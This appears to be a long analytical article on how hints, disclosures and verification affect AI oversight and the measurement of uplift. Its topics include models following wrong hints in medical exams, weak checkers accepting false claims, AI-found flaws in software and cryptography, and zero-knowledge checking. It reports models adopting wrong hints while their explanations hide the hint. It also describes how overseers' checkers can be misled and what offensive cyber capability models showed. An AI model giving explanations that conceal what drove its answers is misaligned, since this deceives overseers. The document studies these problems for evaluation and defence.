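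Guo and colleagues also compared the models with an ideal reasoner. Suppose a source is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. It names X with probability r if X is correct, and with probability (1 − r)/3 if X is wrong. The ratio of these probabilities gives the ideal shift:

log(3r/(1 − r)).

At r = 25%, the source is guessing, so the shift should be zero. Below 25%, the hint is evidence against X, so the shift should be negative. Yet both models moved towards X even when told that the source was never right. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have increased the shift by 5.89, but it increased by only 1.46 for Qwen and 0.40 for Gemma.

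Hints from the dog and the friend usually swayed a model on the same questions, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.89. Hints from the malicious source followed this pattern less closely. An overseer could therefore use harmless hints to find questions on which a checker is easy to mislead.

### Right and wrong hints in medicine

Models this small may be unusually suggestible, but larger ones have followed wrong hints too. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models from 2025 the same 100 medical exam questions with no hint, a right hint or a wrong hint. The hints were blunt, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B."

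| Measure | ChatGPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the hinted option when it was right | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Chose the hinted option when it was wrong | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Changed its answer because of a wrong hint | 72% | 77% | 82% |
| Fall in accuracy with a wrong hint | 65 points | 69 points | 74 points |
| Mentioned the wrong hint in its explanation | Almost never | 51% | Almost never |

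The first two rows show *hint adherence*, the share of answers that match the hint. The third shows a *flip rate*, which leaves out cases where the model would have chosen the hinted option anyway. The distinction matters most for right hints, because the models answered roughly nine in ten questions correctly without help and so would have agreed with most of those hints anyway.

The wording of the hints may make the result look worse than it is. A person who read "the correct answer is option B" in an exam might also assume that the examiner had supplied it. Afolabi and colleagues accept that it may be unsurprising that models trained to follow instructions comply. But an overseer reading the explanations would usually have seen no sign that the hint had decided the answer. Claude followed wrong hints about as often as the other models, even though it mentioned them much more.

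### A claim is also a hint

A weak model asked to check a strong model's answer sees that answer, which may have the same effect as a hint. Suppose half of a set of claims are right, and a checker accepts right and wrong claims as often as ChatGPT-5 adopted right and wrong hints. It would accept every right claim and 74% of the wrong ones, so only 57% of the accepted claims would be right. If the overseer instead asked the same model the questions without showing it the claims, and accepted only claims that matched its answers, about 90% or more of the accepted claims would be right.

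Models might be more careful when someone asks them to check a claim, so these figures point to a risk but don't predict how large it would be. Hiding the claim also doesn't work for discoveries that only the strong model can make.

An overseer who relies on a checker's approval of a claim needs to know how often the checker accepts similar claims that are false. If it accepts a share *s* of true claims and a share *f* of false ones, its approval multiplies the odds that a claim is true by *s*/*f*. With *s* at 95%, approval multiplies the odds by about 1.2 if *f* is 80% and by 19 if *f* is 5%. The small models that flagged both the faulty and the repaired FreeBSD function had a ratio of 1.

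The false claims have to match the true ones in form, detail, confidence and stated source. Establishing a low error rate also requires many false claims. A checker that rejects all 20 false claims in a test could still accept about one in seven such claims in general.

Good matches are hard to make when the result is new. An overseer can change a number or a step in the strong model's proof, but a change made by hand may be easier to notice than the model's own mistakes. A harder test would have the strong model argue for answers the overseer knows are wrong, as in consultancy with assigned answers.

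### A false hint about elliptic curves

People follow false hints too. In 2000, the US standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves that now help secure much of the web. Each curve depends on a "seed", a number that is put through a hash function, which scrambles its input in a way nobody can practically reverse. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explanation, and some people suspected it had picked them to produce curves with a hidden weakness.

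The best available clue came from Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), he remembered hashing a joke message along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". In 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a $12,288 prize for the seeds' origin. *Supercharging the NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds Bounty* describes how Ethereum supporters launched their own effort to find the input behind one seed, guided by the "major hint" in the prize announcement.

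The story was easy to test, since a computer can hash a sentence in far less than a second and a match would have confirmed it. But it was almost impossible to rule out, because each failure eliminated only one possible wording. The failed searches could even look like evidence of a hidden weakness, since anyone who believed in one would expect no such sentence to exist.

Faridi (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* that in October 2026, an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning the joke phrase. Claude solved it in under 30 minutes. The NSA had generated the seeds with drand48, a standard random number generator started from the computer's clock. The program drew 20 bytes at a time and tried each group as a seed until one gave a valid curve.

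The idea replaced an endless search through sentences with a search through about 63 million start times, one for each second in two years, and a computer can try them all. Checking the result is even easier. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) describes writing a new version of the program to reproduce the result. When the generator starts from 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, the 1,842nd candidate is the seed of P-256, one of the most widely used curves. A false explanation would have had practically no chance of producing the same 160-bit number.

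Besides the seeds NIST published, the program accepted about as many that NIST never published, and this is still unexplained. But Valsorda calculates that even if the NSA had chosen freely among the start times and the first 16 acceptable seeds for each, it would have had too few options to target a small class of weak curves.

It isn't clear how much leaving out the joke phrase helped, because the story had been public for years and Claude may have known it from its training data. Running the same model with the story in the prompt would be a better test. The story dated the seeds to 1997, which is right for P-256 and most of the others, so it contained a good location hint as well as the false idea hint that people followed.

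## What happens after a discovery is disclosed

In the experiments on hints, researchers chose what to tell each model. In practice, people also reveal hints when they fix a flaw, warn others about one, or try to prove they have found one.

### A patch is a hint

When developers repair a flaw in an open-source program, anyone can compare the old code with the new and see which lines changed. Attackers can do the same with two versions of a closed-source program, though it takes more work. The change hints at where the flaw is and often at what it is. For example, a new check on a length suggests that the old version accepted lengths it should have refused. Attackers can still use the flaw against anyone who hasn't installed the patch.

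A patch also helps an attacker who uses a weak model, because such a model's main defect is that it can't reliably tell faulty code from repaired code. Three of the six small models in Fort's test couldn't distinguish the repaired FreeBSD function from the faulty one. An attacker who has the patch doesn't need the model to make that judgement, because the developers have already made it. The attacker may still have to work out which of an update's many changes fixed a security flaw.

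The damage depends on how quickly the attack is ready. Suppose that every ten days, half of the remaining users install the patch. An attack ready after three days can reach 81% of the machines, while one that takes 30 days can reach only 12.5%.

Anthropic's tests in spring 2026 suggest that models have become much better at the last step, turning a known flaw into a working attack. Carlini and colleagues used flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine, all of which Firefox 148 fixed. Opus 4.6 produced working attacks in only two of several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview produced working attacks 181 times and took control of the processor's registers, a step short of a full attack, another 29 times.

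Those are 181 successful attempts, not 181 different flaws, and the attacks worked on the JavaScript engine by itself, not on a complete browser. The test started from flaws that a model had already found, so it doesn't show how long a model would need to get from a patch to the flaw behind it. The closest evidence on timing is an anecdote in which Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening to find a way to take over a machine remotely, and had a complete attack by morning. Carlini and colleagues don't report how often this failed.

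Defenders were much slower. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws it had found. Checking caused part of the delay, because Anthropic has professionals confirm the most serious reports by hand before sending them, to avoid flooding developers with bad ones. These reviewers gave the flaw exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 reports. Carlini and colleagues expect they may eventually have to relax this review.

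### Attacks that needed no discovery

Many attackers don't need new flaws, or even recently patched ones. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attackers were using software designed to test an organisation's own defences, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC wrote that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

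This is good evidence that cheap models are useful to attackers who work from public knowledge. It isn't evidence that weak models can reproduce a strong model's discoveries, since none of these attacks involved such a discovery. It also doesn't show how much of the rise AI caused. Without models, some attackers might have used older tools, and organisations that have read about AI attacks may be quicker to recognise and report one.

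Figures on the time between a patch and the first attack can make attackers seem to be getting faster when they aren't. The recorded date is when somebody first noticed an attack, so better detection can shorten the measured delay. Recent flaws also appear to be exploited sooner, because the slow attacks haven't happened yet. Suppose that first attacks come 10, 40 or 100 days after a patch, equally often. The average delay is 50 days for flaws patched a year ago. For flaws patched 60 days ago, only the first two kinds of attack have arrived, so the average is 25 days even though attackers are no faster.

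A real fall in the delay still wouldn't show that AI was responsible. There may be more attackers, or they may be better organised or have switched to flaws that are easier to exploit. Comparing flaws of the same kind over the same length of time would remove some of these problems, but researchers would still need evidence of which attackers had used a model.

### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

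Developers can usually fix a software flaw with an update. A weakness in the mathematics behind a widely used cryptographic method is much harder to fix, because everyone who uses the method has to replace it. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide what to disclose about such weaknesses.

Before the disclosure, AI-assisted proofs were appearing in many areas of mathematics but not in cryptography, and there were rumours that AI companies were holding back results too dangerous to publish. On 28 November, the mathematics consultant Cook (2026) wrote in *Cryptography in the Age of AI* that the missing proofs were evidence for the rumours. Cook also gave a reason to doubt them, which was that proving a widely believed conjecture, such as the Riemann hypothesis, doesn't break encryption, while an attack requires a new idea.

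On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) announced that AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". It urged the operators of the country's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA and two other US agencies said in a joint statement the same day that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed the move. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes the cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti, who was surprised by the NSA's warning and called it "quite rare".

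The agencies named no algorithm, and many people confused the warning with research Anthropic had published on 30 November about lattices, which underlie some of the new post-quantum methods. On 3 December, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the secret discovery concerned other algorithms and was "not in the same ballpark". In a statement the same day, NIST expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards and promised a faster timetable for retiring older ones. Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the statement doesn't seem to address the secret findings.

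Anthropic and OpenAI published their own statement on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They didn't name an algorithm, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also restricted access to the findings and promised stronger safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Both companies brought forward their own move to post-quantum standards by several years, to the first half of 2027.

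### What an announcement gives away

The announcement itself is a hint, because other researchers learn from it that there is something to find and that current AI models can help find it, though not where to look or what method to use. Gowers's first hint for the unit distance problem, "Look for a counterexample", reveals little more than such an announcement does.

Such a hint mainly affects who searches and how long they continue. Suppose a research group thinks there is a 5% chance that a cipher has a weakness within its reach. A search that costs $1 million is worthwhile only if success would be worth more than $20 million. If an announcement raises that estimate to 50%, success need only be worth more than $2 million. The group also has a better reason to continue after its first attempts fail. A vague announcement raises the estimate for any one cipher less than a precise announcement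 does, and neither makes the group more capable.

Specific warnings are more useful to defenders, but they also give attackers better hints. People can't replace a weak method unless they know which one it is. Soghoian describes outsiders trying to infer the secret discovery from the methods that operators were officially told to remove. Those methods are weak evidence of what was discovered, since agencies had other reasons to retire old methods, including the threat from quantum computers. Soghoian also fears that vague warnings will make people panic and rush their upgrades, which could take important systems down.

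Withholding the attack methods probably protects more than withholding the algorithm's name. The name tells an attacker where to look, but few cryptographic algorithms are widely used. If there were ten plausible candidates, and a serious search of each cost the $100,000 that Anthropic spent on each of its HAWK and AES attacks, an attacker without the name would spend at most $900,000 more than one who had it, which a government could easily afford. An attacker who lacks the idea behind an attack can't make up for it by searching more algorithms.

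### Will somebody else find it?

Two companies made separate discoveries within a few months, which suggests that others could make them too. Another researcher nearly made the HAWK discovery, with a weaker AI-assisted attack that came shortly before Anthropic's announcement.

How worrying this is depends on whether the companies found the same weakness, which they did not specify in their statement. If it was the same one, it may be much easier to find than others, and a third group with a similar model would probably find it too. If they found different weaknesses, each may be harder to rediscover, but there are probably more of them.

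Biologists use a similar comparison to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and release them, then count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose one company finds 10 flaws and another finds 8, and 4 are on both lists. The second company found 40% of the first one's flaws. If those flaws are a random sample, the second company found about 40% of all the flaws, so there are about 8 / 0.4 = 20 in total. Companies could share such counts with each other or with a government without publishing any flaw.

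The estimate assumes that the searches are independent and all flaws are equally easy to find. AI companies train similar models on similar data and probably give them similar tests, so their lists should overlap more than independent lists would. That makes the estimated total too low. The overlap is also better evidence of what other leading AI companies would find than of what an attacker with only an open model would find, since a weaker model may miss what both companies found.

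### Openness and restriction

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, wants companies to be careful about what they disclose but not to slow their research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that ciphers earn trust by surviving open attempts to break them. It also argues that nobody can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a handful of companies, so slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses. Goldwasser supports delaying disclosure when defenders need time to respond. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument doesn't depend on which products people use.

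The case for restriction is strongest when defenders need a long time to respond. Some devices check their startup software using cryptography built into the hardware, and the NSA warns that fixing them may mean replacing that hardware. Adversaries also record encrypted messages today, hoping to read them later, and no upgrade can protect a message they already have. Publishing the attack method would help attackers immediately, while most defenders would move to the new standards with or without it.

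However, secrecy protects users only until others rediscover the weakness. If an adversary has a 50% chance of finding it in any given year, the secret has a 71% chance of lasting six months, roughly long enough for Anthropic and OpenAI to move their own systems. It has only a 6% chance of lasting four years, until the end of 2030, which is Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems. So even people who support secrecy should want most users to move much faster than that.

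Soghoian cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA had shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography, and had proposed that any future work require security clearances and give the agency a first look at findings. This restricts research as well as disclosure, which Goldwasser had distinguished. Soghoian thinks it is unwise and won't work, and would prefer that NIST speak for the government and that independent cryptographers be briefed and free to talk. The NSA has a conflict of interest because it gathers foreign intelligence as well as protecting American systems, and a weakness that others don't know about can help it gather intelligence.

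Some restriction still seems right for a method that breaks widely used cryptography, at least until the most important systems have switched to something else. The argument for stopping research is much weaker, because a halt would deprive defenders of the early warning they received in this case and would restrain only the companies that obey it.

### Committing to a secret

Withholding a finding makes it hard for anyone else to check. A *hash commitment* partly solves this. The discoverer writes a document about the finding, runs it through a hash function, and publishes the short result, called a hash. Nobody can practically recover an unpredictable document from its hash, or produce a second document with the same hash. When the discoverer later publishes the document, anyone can hash it and check that the result matches the published hash.

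Carlini and colleagues published hashes of documents about flaws that developers hadn't yet patched. One flaw, in a program that runs virtual machines, let a malicious virtual machine write into the memory of the computer hosting it. For that flaw, they published a 56-character hash and left out the program's name. They promised to replace each hash with the original document once disclosure was complete, at most 135 days after reporting the flaw to the developers.

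A commitment has to contain something unpredictable. If the secret document contained only a file name from a program with 35,000 files, anyone could hash every name and see which one matched. Adding a long random string to the document prevents this.

The hash proves that someone had the document by a certain date, but not that the document is correct. Someone could commit to a thousand guesses and later reveal only the one that turned out right. Readers therefore need to know how many commitments a company has made and whether it opened all of them. Even then, they can't learn whether the finding was real until the document is revealed, which doesn't help an overseer who has to decide before that.

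### Showing the secret to someone else

A trusted third party can give an answer sooner. Whitehouse told journalists that the cryptographic discovery "is new, and that discovery is valid". Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. Whitehouse wouldn't identify the algorithms or say whether the attack needed a quantum computer.

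The public learned that a second agency considered the finding real, but almost nothing more about what it was. But the public had to trust that agency, which is a close partner of the first. It is also unclear from Whitehouse's remarks whether British experts reproduced the attack or only read about it. Adding independent reviewers would strengthen the evidence but also increase the risk of a leak. If each person briefed has a 1% chance of leaking the secret, there is a 39% chance that at least one of 50 people will.

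### Proving it without showing it

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a checker that a claim is true without revealing anything else. A popular illustration uses the picture books in which readers look for Wally in a crowd. To prove to a friend that you have found him, you can cover the page with a much larger sheet of cardboard with a small hole in it, and line up the hole with his face. Your friend sees Wally but can't tell where on the page he is. Your friend also has to check that the right page is behind the cardboard, or you could show a Wally from somewhere else.

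Computer scientists can do the same for any claim whose evidence a program can check efficiently. A company could prove that it has an input that crashes a certain program without revealing the input, because running the program is an ordinary computation. In principle, it could also prove that it has a Lean proof that Lean's kernel accepts. This would let an overseer check the claim without exposing any of the evidence to someone trying to misuse the finding. The claim would still give them a hint, because it has to name the program or state the theorem.

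Many judgements about AI outputs depend on a person, a laboratory or a website, so they aren't ordinary computations. Suppose a company's AI model designs a drug, and a potential partner wants evidence that it passes certain tests before learning its structure. A laboratory needs a sample to run the tests, and anyone with a sample can work out the structure. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) call an outside source of answers, such as the laboratory, an *oracle*. They prove that no general method lets someone check every claim that depends on an oracle without learning the secret.

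The proof uses a huge table of random zeros and ones. Each row stands for a possible molecule, each column stands for a test, and a zero means the molecule passed that test. The claim is that some row contains only zeros, and the secret is which row. With 20 tests and 2²⁰ molecules, about a million, there is one such row on average and a 37% chance that there is none. Both sides can look up any entry, but only by naming its row.

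Suppose there is no all-zero row. A cheat can pick a row at random, pretend it contains only zeros, and otherwise behave like an honest prover. If the checker never looks at that row, it sees what it would see if the claim were true, so it accepts. To catch the cheat, the checker has to look at the row, which requires knowing which one it is. A protocol that reliably catches cheats must therefore reveal the secret row when the prover is honest.

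The result holds even if the checker can take much longer than the original computation, and even if the protocol only has to stop the checker from recovering the whole secret. Adding a second debater doesn't help. If both debaters know the secret, the dishonest one can tell the judge. If only one knows it, the opponent and the judge together are in the same position as the single checker, so they have to learn it between them.

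Private checking may still be possible in some cases. The proof needs only one kind of computation for which every protocol fails, and it uses an oracle whose answers are random and unrelated to one another. Real molecules with similar structures, by contrast, often behave similarly. Some checks may also never require a question that reveals the secret.

Chiesa and colleagues also show how to avoid the problem by changing the oracle. It has to attach a digital signature to each answer, covering both the question and the answer. The protocol then works as follows:

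1. The AI system runs the check on its secret data and collects the oracle's signed answers.
2. It keeps the questions, answers and signatures to itself.
3. It gives the checker a zero-knowledge proof that it has data and signed answers with which the check succeeds.

The checker no longer has to query the oracle, because the signatures show that the answers are genuine and verifying a signature is an ordinary computation. The checker also does far less work than the original check requires. Unlike debate, the protocol doesn't need an honest opponent, and unlike rewinding, it works even when a single wrong answer could change the result.

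It does require trusting the signer to sign only genuine answers and keep the signing key secret. The signer also sees every question, so the laboratory in the example still learns about the molecule. This is a more precise version of briefing a third party, because the signer only has to answer particular questions and the proof covers everything done with the answers. But if the signer makes an honest mistake, it will carry through to the conclusion, and the checker won't see the wrong answer.

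The mathematical guarantee also assumes *collision-resistant* hash functions, for which nobody can practically find two inputs with the same hash. Anyone using the protocol to prove that they had found a secret weakness in cryptography would have to build the protocol from methods the weakness doesn't affect, and telling the checker which methods those are would give another hint about the weakness.

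## How to measure uplift when the search can be directed

Before releasing a strong model or publishing some of its findings, a developer needs to know how much doing so would help people who want to misuse them. *Uplift* is how much a model raises a user's chance of success compared with the tools they would otherwise use. Most tests measure uplift at a single level of prior knowledge, even though a hint can greatly change the result.

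### Trials with people

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give a model to people chosen at random and compare their results with those of people who don't have one. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran such a trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that represent the steps of making a virus. Half could use leading models from mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. Of the people with models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others.

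That is four people against five, too few to measure the effect precisely. The models could have cut the success rate by three quarters or multiplied it by 2.6. People with models got further through the procedures, which suggests a modest benefit. An analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that models make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the range of plausible values (0.74 to 2.62) includes the possibility of no benefit.

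Hong and colleagues gave participants almost no hints. They told participants what to achieve but not how, and included irrelevant items in the list of available materials. Both groups could look for procedures online, and both named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

This makes the trial realistic for a novice working alone, but it makes uplift hard to detect because almost everyone fails. If models raise a 6.6% success rate by a factor of 1.4, a trial needs about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If better instructions raised the internet group's success rate to 50% and models still multiplied it by 1.4, about 90 people per group would be enough. The factor might change with better instructions, which is a reason to test both levels.

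*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found much larger uplift on biology problems that people can solve at a computer. Its 57 novices had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The paper reports that those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is probably an odds ratio, because the largest rise on any one set of problems was only about fourfold. An odds ratio of 4.16 would turn a 10% chance of success into 32%, or a 50% chance into 81%.

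The hint level varied across the tasks in this study. In one task, the researchers gave novices the published paper that described the key method. They note that this tested whether novices could interpret the paper, not whether they could find it, and that it probably reduced the measured uplift. Without a second group that had to search for the paper, we can't tell the size of any reduction.

Trials of defenders raise the same issue. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people repair four faulty programs, two with a model's help and two without. They have 30 minutes for each. The researchers withhold the type and location of the flaw because diagnosing it is part of the task. But the participants still know that each program has a flaw, and a program's maintainers often don't know that.

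Both biology trials are also limited because their comparison groups couldn't use any AI model, so the results measure uplift over the internet alone. For a decision about a new model today, the comparison group should have the best open models, since anyone can already use those.

### Automated tests and safety thresholds

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so developers and outside evaluators mostly give models tasks that software can score. *AgentCyberRange*, whose website hints separate location from type, also includes simulated company networks, where the agent first gets only an entry point, then a map of the network, and finally details of known weaknesses. The best of the six systems tested, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, solved 16.1% of the website tasks without hints and 33.0% with them. On the networks, its score rose from 31.7% to 46.3%.

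These figures show what a system can do at each level, but measuring uplift requires comparing them with what people could do without that system. Comparing a new model with an old one gives a rough idea, but the result depends heavily on the tasks. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the new model averaged 100% on one set of short network tasks, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94%. The difference was only six points because the tasks had become too easy to separate the two models.

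Developers use such results to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI rates a model's cyber capabilities as "Critical" if it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems "without human intervention", or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets "given only a high level desired goal". Both criteria are at the lowest hint level, so a model that meets neither falls below the threshold even if it succeeds whenever an expert tells it where to look.

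The threshold is also based on what a model can do rather than how much it adds to existing tools. If open models reached the same level, a new model could still be rated Critical even if it provided little uplift. Some decisions do use trials with people. According to Zhang, Knight and colleagues, Anthropic's trials with novices contributed to its decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. They add that earlier trials of this kind had very few participants, for example 8 to 10, which is too few to also compare hint levels.

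### A head start in a network test

A test can also give help that its designers didn't intend. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

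However, a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. They still had no login details, but in effect they started like an attacker who already had a foothold in the network.

The perfect scores therefore apply only to a model that starts with this access. Suppose a model always takes over the network from a foothold but can get a foothold only 30% of the time. It would score 100% in the test AISI ran and 30% in the one AISI had designed. The real success rate from outside could be anywhere from near zero to near 100%.

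A test can reasonably start from a foothold, as long as readers know what its score measures. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes its earlier simulated networks as beginning at "the point of initial network access". AISI reported the error and plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version, which will show how much the foothold helps each model.

The error affects how strongly the test supports other conclusions. AISI says its results support OpenAI's Critical rating, partly because the models planned and carried out a complete attack on a well-protected target. But the models could skip an early part of that attack. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra couldn't successfully attack fully hardened targets. The two evaluators may have meant different things by "hardened", but different starting positions could also explain some of the disagreement.

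AISI describes its results as "a floor, not a ceiling", since a larger budget or better software around the model could improve them. That is right for a model with the same starting access, but a model that starts outside, without that access, could do worse.

The test also had no comparison group, and Zorz notes that AISI didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures provide a rough baseline, and the comparison seems fair if all the models had the same extra access. Against that baseline, the new models' advantage was 100 points on Zero Energy, compared with 6 points on Irregular's network tasks.

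### Uplift at each hint level

To include prior knowledge in the measurement, we can define uplift separately for each hint level *h*:

uplift at *h* = success rate with the model at *h* − success rate with existing tools at *h*.

Both success rates have to be measured with the same hint. If the new model gets a hint and the old tools don't, the measured uplift will include the effect of the hint as well as that of the model.

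Uplift can rise and then fall as hints get better, even if the stronger model's odds of success stay a fixed multiple of those of the best existing tools. In the following illustration, that multiple is 50.

| Hint | Existing tools | New model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 9% | 9 points |
| Moderate | 12% | 87% | 75 points |
| Detailed | 90% | 99.8% | 10 points |

The task is so hard without a hint that both models usually fail, and so easy with a detailed hint that both usually succeed. An evaluator who tested only with no hint or a detailed one would conclude that the new model adds about 10 points, and might approve its release, even though it would add 75 points for a user with a moderate hint.

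A single score can also lead a developer to overestimate the protection gained by restricting a model. A test without a hint may show a large gap between the restricted model and open ones, but most of that gap may disappear if the hint gets out.

### Before and after a leak

Suppose a strong model can find and exploit a certain kind of flaw 60% of the time without help and 90% of the time with a hint. A freely available weak model succeeds 2% of the time without the hint and 70% with it. The weak model is the best existing tool, so it is the baseline.

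| | Strong model | Weak model | Strong model's uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a leak | 60% | 2% | 58 points |
| After a leak | 90% | 70% | 20 points |

If the chance of a leak is *q*, the strong model's average uplift is 58(1 − *q*) + 20*q*, or 58 − 38*q*, points. If *q* is 0.5, the average uplift is 39 points.

The strong model's uplift falls because the leak lets attackers who have only the weak model succeed 70% of the time instead of 2%. The 68-point increase in their success rate is the proliferation risk, so the lower uplift doesn't mean that the leak has made anyone safer. A test without hints would miss this increase entirely.

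For an attacker who has only the weak model, the table also shows that adding the strong model raises the chance of success to 60%, while adding the hint instead raises it to 70%. So in this example, a developer that guards its model but publishes the hint has protected the one that would help this attacker less.

The average of 39 points treats the chance of a leak as fixed, but releasing the strong model would raise that chance. If ten users independently searched for the same flaw, each with a 60% chance of finding it, at least one would almost certainly succeed, and anyone who did could pass on a hint. A developer should therefore estimate the chance of a leak separately for each option it is considering.

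The delay that restriction provides also depends on the hint level. In internal tests in 2025, AISI found that open models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models on cyber tasks, and its later results show a smaller gap. Open models may catch up on hinted tasks well before they do on unhinted ones. If so, a delay measured without hints will overstate how long users are protected after a leak.

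### A scale of hints

The first step in a better test is to fix the hints before running any models. A scale for software flaws and mathematical results might look like this:

| Hint level | Software flaw | Mathematical result |
|---|---|---|
| None | The program's code | The problem |
| Existence | The program has a serious flaw | Someone has found a counterexample |
| Location | The faulty file or function | Seldom has an equivalent |
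| Idea | The type of flaw | The method or field that works |
| Location and idea | Both of the above | An outline of the main steps |
| Full result | The complete report | The complete proof |

Testing location hints and idea hints separately and together shows whether they help more in combination. The existence level matches what companies reveal when they announce a discovery without giving details.

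Every model should attempt the same tasks at every level. With 100 tasks per level, an uplift of 20 points, from 70% to 90%, has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, or somewhat less if the models tend to fail on the same tasks. With ten tasks, the margin would be over 30 points. Trials with people can't easily cover so many levels. If Hong and colleagues had divided their participants among six levels, each group would have had about 13 people. It makes more sense to test every level with models alone, then choose one or two for a trial with people.

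### Equal budgets

A success rate also depends on how many attempts the model gets. In *AgentCyberRange*, GPT-5.5 found 16.1% of the website flaws in an average attempt, but 28.2% in at least one of three attempts. Two more attempts therefore added 12 percentage points, not far below the 17 that hints added.

Comparing models over an equal number of attempts isn't always fair, because a weak model may cost much less to run. If the weak model in the leak example costs a fiftieth as much as the strong one, a user can run it 50 times for the price of one strong attempt. If those 50 attempts are independent, at least one will succeed 64% of the time, compared with 60% for the single strong attempt. The strong model's 58-point uplift would then become a 4-point disadvantage.

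Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that misunderstands a problem may do so every time. The user also needs an easy way to recognise the successful attempt. Evaluators should therefore measure success at several budgets instead of calculating it from one. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery or Memorization?*, first gave models 20 minutes and $5 per task, then raised both limits on a set of hard tasks. With the higher limits, models succeeded in only 8 of 160 attempts. Four of those successes came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which hadn't been in the first test, so the extra budget accounts for at most 4 successes in the original six systems' 120 attempts.

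Safeguards need to be handled the same way at every level. In that experiment, safeguards ended up blocking all 20 of GPT-6 Astra's attempts, so those attempts don't show what the model could have done. *AgentCyberRange* left out 12 attempts that Claude Opus 4.7 refused to continue, while AISI switched safeguards off. These approaches measure different things, because an attacker who uses a company's service has to get past its safeguards, while one who runs an open model can usually remove them.

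### False alarms and the cost of sorting them

Fort's test on repaired code showed why evaluators also need matched cases with no flaw, such as the repaired version of each faulty program. They should include these cases at every hint level and word the hints as they do for the faulty programs. A location hint should sometimes point to a sound function, and an idea hint should sometimes name a type of flaw that the code doesn't contain.

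Yang and colleagues use repaired programs to check their scoring software, which should report a success on the faulty version and none on the repaired one. Repaired programs can also be used to measure how often models raise false alarms, but the results don't show this because the models never see the repaired versions.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*, developed harmless code that looks dangerous and is very difficult to rule out as a flaw. With the same budget, five models found 39% to 60% fewer real flaws in programs when this code was added. The researchers intended it as a defence, but it would also make a demanding test of false alarms, because they can prove it is harmless.

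The decoys work because checking takes up most of a searcher's time. In 300 searches by one small model, checking a suspected flaw took about 11 times as long as thinking of one. The model spent 74% of its time on checking and abandoned 63% of the checks it started. An evaluation that counts only the time spent producing suspicions therefore leaves out most of the work.

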